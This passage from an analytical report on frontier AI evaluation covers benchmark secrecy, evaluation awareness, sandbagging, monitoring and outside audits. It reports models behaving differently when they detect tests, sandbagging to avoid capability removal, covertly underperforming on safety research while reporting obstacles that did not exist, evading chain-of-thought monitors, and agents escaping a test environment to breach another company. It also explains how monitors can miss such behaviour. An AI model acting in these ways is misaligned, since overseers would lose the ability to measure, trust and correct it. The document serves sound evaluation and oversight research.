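The difference between how well a model does alone and how well a novice does with its help can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. DualChem's scores may therefore overstate the help a novice would get today, though they could be a better guide to what a more skilled user could achieve.

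Outsiders can't examine DualChem's questions as they examined those of SWE-bench Pro, Scale's earlier benchmark. They can't examine most of FrontierMath either, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of its problems. A standard could require developers of hidden tests to give a random sample to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement. If 42% of a test's problems are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is about 0.1%. But the earlier checks of FrontierMath suggest that the experts might miss many of the errors.

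A hidden test may also be less secret than it seems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Before the June corrections, that part included 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 so it could check whether OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company had seen. With so few problems, however, the check can reliably detect only a large difference. For a model that scores about 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 29 percentage points.

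Testing itself also exposes the tasks, because questions to a closed model usually pass through its developer's servers. When METR tests open models, it uses only hosting companies that can promise to keep no data.

### How examinations renew their questions

Even a sound and secret test stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The corrections in June explain little of this rise. Even if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% on the original 50 would have meant only about 8% on the sound ones.

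School and licensing examinations also become less accurate when reused, because candidates tell later candidates what they were asked. Examiners therefore keep a large bank of questions and add to it continually. They often include new, unscored questions in a live examination to find out how hard those questions are. To keep scores comparable, they can also repeat some old questions, called anchors, in each new version. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, and the examiners adjust the scores, which is called equating.

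NIST's mixed model can do the same for AI tests. It sets log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*, where *p* is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, *a* is the AI model's ability and *b* is the question's easiness. Suppose all the anchors have *b* = 0 and an AI model answers 73% of them correctly, which gives *a* = 1. If it answers 50% of the new questions correctly, they have *b* = −1. A later model that answers 73% of the new questions correctly must then have *a* = 2, so it would have scored 88% on the anchors. The tester can put both models on one scale without showing the second model the old questions.

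Methods of this kind, known as item response theory, also show when a question no longer provides much information about a model's ability. That information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly, so a question it answers correctly 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much as one it answers correctly half the time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

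However, equating is harder with AI models than with people. If the first model in the example had memorised some anchors and scored 88% on them, the tester would estimate its ability at 2 and conclude that the new questions were harder than they are. Every later ability estimate on that scale would be too high.

Examiners can also estimate how hard a question is from thousands of fairly similar candidates. Only a few dozen frontier models exist, and running one model many times shows only how hard the question is for that model. A new training method can make one kind of question much easier and leave another unchanged, so no single adjustment is right for every model. Models may also improve so quickly that they soon answer nearly all the anchors correctly. The tester then needs a chain of test versions, each with new anchors, and the errors in the links accumulate. If each link has an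 independent standard error of 3 points, four links have a combined standard error of 6 points.

AI testers have an advantage over human examiners because they can keep an old open model unchanged and give it every new version of a test, whereas a candidate from ten years ago has since learned or forgotten things. A standard could name a set of such reference models and require testers to publish these models' scores with each new version. This would work as long as the reference models could solve some of the new tasks, so testers would have to keep adding stronger models.

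With regular updates, equating could probably track progress over a year or two and allow testers to replace leaked questions. It would be much less reliable for keeping a pass mark equivalent over a decade. It also relies on candidates trying to do well, but a model that detects a test of dangerous capabilities may hold back.

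## Can a test be trusted when the model can tell it is being tested?

Frontier models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, for instance by the test's formatting or by a web page that looks artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness.

A test result becomes misleading if the model recognises the test and then behaves differently from how it would with real users, or sandbags, which means underperforming on purpose. Recognition alone does no harm, and it does not automatically lead to either behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

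When a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested, this mainly makes tests of tendencies less reliable, since they are supposed to predict what the model will do in ordinary use. It can also affect safeguard tests, since a model may refuse a request that looks like a test and agree to a more natural one. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, makes capability tests less reliable because it gives a dangerous model a reassuringly low score. Awareness can also raise a capability score if the model uses that knowledge to cheat. After a search for unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, Anthropic marked three more of Claude Opus 4.6's answers as wrong, which lowered its score only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

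### How often models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often.

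Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. But a set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, while successive OpenAI models differed by only 0.02 or 0.03. A standard that required an awareness score would therefore have to specify how testers choose the questions.

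These experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To find out what it notices unprompted, testers usually look for remarks about testing in its reasoning or answers, which can give a very different result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports UK AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but only 2.3% of its interactions included a remark about being evaluated, down from 11%. A tester who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

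Awareness can also grow without anyone training for it. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and newer models to be more capable, they reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen.

Published rates of test awareness in recent models are high. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. In a separate OpenAI study, six models mentioned the test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs. The tests and the ways of counting differ, so these figures don't form a trend.

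### What models do with it

Some models behave very differently when told that someone may be watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Telling the models that their answers might be monitored changed how often they followed the rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points. None of the ten was a leading model of 2026, and the prompts mentioned the monitoring explicitly, whereas in most tests a model has to infer it.

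The usual worry is that a model will behave better in a test than in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to its system card. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite with six models at OpenAI. All six did worse in a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations in de-identified records from Codex. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

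The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a planted instruction and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and telling them the wrong one substantially lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of the stated purpose.

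An Anthropic experiment also found worse behaviour under test conditions. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model still refused ordinary users' requests for help with terrorism, but that Anthropic could get it to comply by saying its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the score.

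### Underperforming on purpose

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling a model that a high score will have unwelcome consequences and comparing its answers with those it gives without that information. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed.

In one test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of questions correctly. It showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison condition, and in some it named the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The correct answers show that this awareness need not lower a capability score. They are weaker evidence that the model would never sandbag, because it may have recognised that the test was checking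 its honesty.

OpenAI's researchers found the clearest recent case of underperformance during ordinary work. They noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities work. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks suspect but does not want to refuse openly.

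Whatever the motive, any tester could use the same design to look for sandbagging in a capability test. Detecting a drop from 16% to 10% with 80% power would take about 490 independent items under each description, or fewer if the same items appear under both.

### Cars and patients

Most product testing assumes that a product behaves the same in the test as in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven.

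Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. But a language model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone designing it in, and no separate piece of code contains it. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because even 30,000 runs without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in situations the model would not take for a test.

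Medical researchers handle a related problem by blinding patients, so that they don't know whether they received the drug or a placebo. Patients still know they are in a trial, but this affects both groups, so much of its influence cancels out when the groups are compared. A tester comparing two AI models gets the same benefit only if both models react to the test in the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help rank models, even though it misstated how often each would fail. A pass mark depends on the actual failure rate, so it needs either a test that the model cannot distinguish from real use or a way to measure how much the model's failure rate differs between the two.

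### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test less recognisable by starting from real conversations. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This gives a realistic mix of requests, though the mix changes over time.

Traces of the earlier model remain in a conversation even after its final messages are regenerated. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models. Similar differences persisted after they regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation.

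Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on their surroundings. If an agent runs a command that nobody ran in the original session, the output has to be simulated. OpenAI uses another language model for this and warns that inconsistencies in the simulated output can reveal the test. UK AISI has had some success with coding agents, building test sessions that models could distinguish from its own staff's real use only about as well as by guessing. But OpenAI expects later models to recognise test environments that seemed realistic to earlier ones, so a test could not be permanently approved as realistic under a standard.

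Real use also contains few of the situations that matter most, such as an opportunity to disable a safeguard. Testers have to add these situations, which may themselves alert the model that it is being tested. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also says in its 2026 risk report that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that it will maintain other arguments for safety.

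### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can search it for signs that the model has recognised a test or decided to underperform. Hsu and Arnesen's study depended on the chain of thought, because a success rate alone would not have shown which purpose the models had inferred.

This check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less of the information a monitor needs to catch misbehaviour. When Astra underperformed on safety research, its reasoning in most sessions showed no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

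UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than any model tested before it. Monitors can also watch a model's actions, and Forkast reports that Astra's misbehaviour was easier to detect from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Watching actions helps when an agent deletes a file, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not solve the problem or chose not to.

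A model's remark about testing is good evidence that it knows it is being tested, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

### Reading internal activity

To process text, a language model turns it into long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property of the text from those numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts from real use in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

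Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model knew it was being tested. According to hugobowne's notes on the system card in *Evaluation Awareness*, 6.5% of turns in the behavioural tests showed clear internal signs of awareness that the model did not mention. In 0.8% of turns the model mentioned a test without clear internal signs, and in 0.3% both occurred. Counting only the model's remarks would therefore have missed most of the awareness. But the internal method also missed roughly three quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test, and a further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, so neither method is reliable enough to validate the other.

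Researchers can also suppress the internal signals and see whether behaviour changes, which comes closer to measuring what the tester wants to know. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour rose in some cases when Anthropic did this, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful requests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in reality than in tests, or reasoning about whether a situation is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case suppression removes a safeguard that would also work in real use.

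Testers who suppress a model's signals that it is being tested need a control, such as an equally large change to unrelated signals, to show that they have not simply disrupted the model. They also need access to the model's internals, which outside testers of closed models usually lack.

### Watching after release

Real use is the only setting that needs no simulation. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and has also learned a good deal from limited internal use. In one case, a model built to work for very long periods behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and restored access after strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI says that improving a model's results on such tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging evidence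 that the tests measure something real, though it comes only from the developer.

Monitoring also has limits. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. Failure rates are hard to compare between models because their users may differ. A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the OpenAI study, models mentioned a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. This is worrying if a model takes more risks when it thinks the consequences are simulated.

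Monitoring cannot replace a test before release, because a failure found after release may already have done harm. But it can show whether the test predicted the failure rate correctly. A developer could release a model to a small group first, compare the observed rate with the predicted one, and widen access only if they agree.

### What a standard could require now

Li and colleagues recommend that testers report awareness scores alongside their safety results. A standard could already require this for every behavioural test. The tester would publish how often the model mentioned a test and, where anyone could examine the model's internal activity, how often that activity suggested awareness. The tester would also explain how it measured each and give separate results for runs with and without signs of awareness.

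The separate results show how much depends on the aware runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 runs, and the tester finds signs of awareness in 400 others. The overall rate is 0.6%, and the rate in the remaining 600 runs is 1%. But if nobody knows how the model would have behaved in the 400 runs without recognising the test, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. Dropping the 400 runs would not solve the problem, because the most dangerous situations may also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

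Deciding when a result should no longer count is harder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A fixed limit, such as 20% awareness, would be simple but often wrong. GPT-5.5 would have failed it in a test where it answered almost everything correctly. A model that recognised the test without saying so would pass, so the limit would also reward developers for training models not to mention their awareness.

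A better rule would depend on how much awareness changes the result. The tester would run the test as usual, then again with the stated purpose changed or the model's internal signals of being tested suppressed. If the model misbehaved in 1% of ordinary runs and 3% of altered ones, it would pass the first test and fail the second under a 2% limit, so the result should count as inconclusive. For capability tests, the tester would compare matched tasks under different descriptions and use the higher score. A developer with an inconclusive result could still argue for release, but only by relying on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves.

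With this rule, a tester can detect only the reactions they manage to provoke or suppress. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far less undesirable behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR believes that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

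## Can an outsider check the result?

To check a developer's test result, an outsider needs a record of what the testers ran, enough access to rerun the tests or try others, and the freedom to publish the findings. Even full access helps only the developer if the evaluator can't publish, and an evaluator with only a system card to work from will have little to report.

Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders more access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

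### What a written record can show

The easiest check requires only documents. The mistake in the formula for agents' consistency was found this way. If METR published the graded runs behind its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader could calculate a fourth, using a different rule for handling cheating, without access to the model.

Reporting templates set out what such a record should contain. STREAM, published in 2025, covers chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' model reports and comes with a three-page form. Staufer and colleagues have proposed "audit cards", which also state the level and type of access the auditor had. OpenAI asks for similar details of the set-up, resources and checks in its playbook. These lists overlap enough that a common template should be fairly easy to agree on.

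However, an outsider cannot tell from a template whether the developer ran a test and left it out. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

An outsider can also review a developer's own experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and it reviewed and approved METR's post about the work.

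### From queries to company records

Researchers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, though they draw the boundaries differently. Company records add a further level.

| Access | What the outsider receives | What the outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Whether a benchmark score holds up, and how the model responds to new prompts | Which model and filters produced the answers |
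| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of tokens | How close the model came to a different answer | What happened inside the model |
| White-box | The model's internal activity, and sometimes its weights (the numbers set by training) | Whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it | How training produced the behaviour |
| Company records | Training data, earlier versions, monitoring logs, documents and interviews | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether staff followed their own rules | Whether the records are complete |

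An evaluation can combine parts of several levels of access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could access the model only through queries, but it could read the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. The time allowed for testing also matters. Some outside testers get less than a week before release, which leaves little time to fix a broken harness, while others get more than 20 business days.

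Evidence on how much deeper access helps is mixed. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that the experimenters had hidden in the model, but a team that could only query it did not. However, Parrack and colleagues found that deception detectors that read a model's internal activity did only slightly better than detectors that did not.

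### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which cites both experiments, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what an auditor gains from access, data and computing power. The auditor in their simulations is a small neural network called a probe. They trained it on cases where they knew the truth and tested it on new ones. They varied how much access the probe had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

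In one simulation, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe query each one between 4 and 100 times. With all but the smallest probes, going from few queries to many reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the outputs, so an auditor with enough queries doesn't need access to the internals.

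To catch a dishonest developer, the auditor needed access to more than the model's final predictions. In this simulation, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's real response to a different query, chosen to give a different answer with about the same confidence. Probes given only the final prediction had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The classifiers process their input in three stages, called hidden layers. Access to the last layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05, probably because the first layer retains more information about the input. More queries helped most when the probe had access to the hidden layers, but beyond about 100 per classifier they made little difference.

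Outside testers face a similar problem when they cannot tell which model is running behind a developer's interface. But the developer would also supply the internal data and could falsify it. Goyal and colleagues argue that data from many layers is harder to fake convincingly than one answer, though they add that an auditor would need many samples and a sophisticated probe to detect a fake.

The remaining simulation used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to lie. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and classified the reply as a lie or not. The table shows the probe's average AUROC.

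| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor with limited bargaining power might do better to ask for one layer and many transcripts than for the whole model. This varied between models, however, and for Mistral's model, enough data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

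These results depended heavily on the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on others, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, Llama's and Mistral's probes were no better than guessing. More data generally made the probes slightly worse on other kinds of lie, probably because they learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

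The simulations are better evidence about which kind of access suits which question than about how much access a frontier model would require. The classifiers take five numbers as input and have fewer than 1,000 parameters. The language models are much more realistic, but the researchers tested them on one task, mostly on lies the models were instructed to tell, and the researchers knew which replies were lies. Nobody has a reliable set of labelled examples of a frontier model sandbagging without being told to. Other auditing methods might also reveal more with the same access. A standard could still follow the researchers' main recommendation and specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

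### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The scope also widens, from mainly a particular system at the lower levels to the whole organisation at the higher ones.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

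The levels would discourage developers from presenting a limited review as a full audit. A developer could truthfully report that an outside group had found no serious problems after a week of queries, but readers would see from an AAL-1 label that the group had relied largely on the developer's cooperation.

The proposal would also make conclusions expire under specified conditions. For example, an auditor's approval of a model with a certain filter would lapse automatically if the developer later changed the filter. Companies could correct factual errors in a report, but auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. A separate body would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does for financial auditors in the United States.

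Several of the 48 contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. This is a reason to let someone else decide when an audit qualifies, though it does not make the levels less useful.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can check when a company invites them in after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, carried out the only outside investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices and invited them back twice, for six days in total.

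Three researchers had at most 18 working days on site between them. They could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also acknowledged that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many agents do when they work together.

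Goyal and colleagues list further limits. The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators also could not query the main model involved in the breach. They could study what the agents had done, but could not change the agents' instructions and see whether they would do it again, so they could describe the breach with more confidence than they could explain it.

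The work was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only the companies' own accounts. But a standard for such investigations should let investigators add questions as they learn more, and require the developer to preserve the exact model and test environment so that others can repeat the important steps.

### Testing before the model is finished

The breach began in a test environment, before any customer was involved. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, so a check that covers only the final version can come too late.

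Apollo Research (2026), which studies scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), gives another reason to start earlier. It argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Evaluators can also compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. In joint research, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions. A test of the finished model might detect this tendency, but it would not show that it had grown during training or what had rewarded it.

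OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. But an evaluator who has a few checkpoints without the training data and logs can see only that the behaviour changed, and has to guess why.

UK AISI describes a testing schedule that would continue after release. Testers would retest when a model surpassed the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer added a significant feature such as web search, and when outside advances affected what users could get from the model. Retesting would also address the problem that negative results are provisional, though each retest takes time that evaluators could spend on a new model.

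Developers reasonably object that outsiders know much less about a training run than the people who ran it. Apollo Research agrees but replies that detecting scheming requires different skills, which one outside group can develop and use at several companies. This arrangement only works if such assessments become normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum takes a compatible position, that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it.

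### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. That month, Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

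OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access, and a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
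| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

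This is considerably more than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it makes new kinds of claims testable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. A claim that models have never attempted subversion would be the hardest to support. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contained an attempt. Even if its method never missed any, up to about 1,000 sessions in a million could still contain attempts.

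Critics mostly object that the agreements give less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

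In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who can request documents only by subject may never learn that a relevant one exists.

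OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the company's commitments under the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. The comparison seems fair, because the project's main audience is the company's own researchers. A standard should count such work as help with safety rather than as an independent check.

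### Who controls the report

In October, Reuters reported on a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies would make public. Evaluators have had limited freedom to decide what they publish. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The November terms are better for at least two of the evaluators, Apollo and Transluce. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms do not allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

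These rights make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. If Apollo reports that it could not assess one of its four claims because OpenAI withheld the logs, readers know that claim is unconfirmed.

Two gaps are more serious. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one, so the public will not learn from the report about a severe problem found only in that model. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it but is part of the organisation under review.

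The second gap concerns what employees tell evaluators. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that colleagues skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, and no document mentions it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal but not the missed check. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, which is a legitimate aim, but it also lets the company judge evidence about itself.

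Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment is not truly independent when the company has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. A company has good reason to screen outsiders who work in its offices for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a much weaker claim to choose which employees they may question.

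### Secrets on both sides

Developers do have secrets worth protecting. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper copy. Weights, source code and training methods would reveal far more, and publishing a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker before the developer fixes it.

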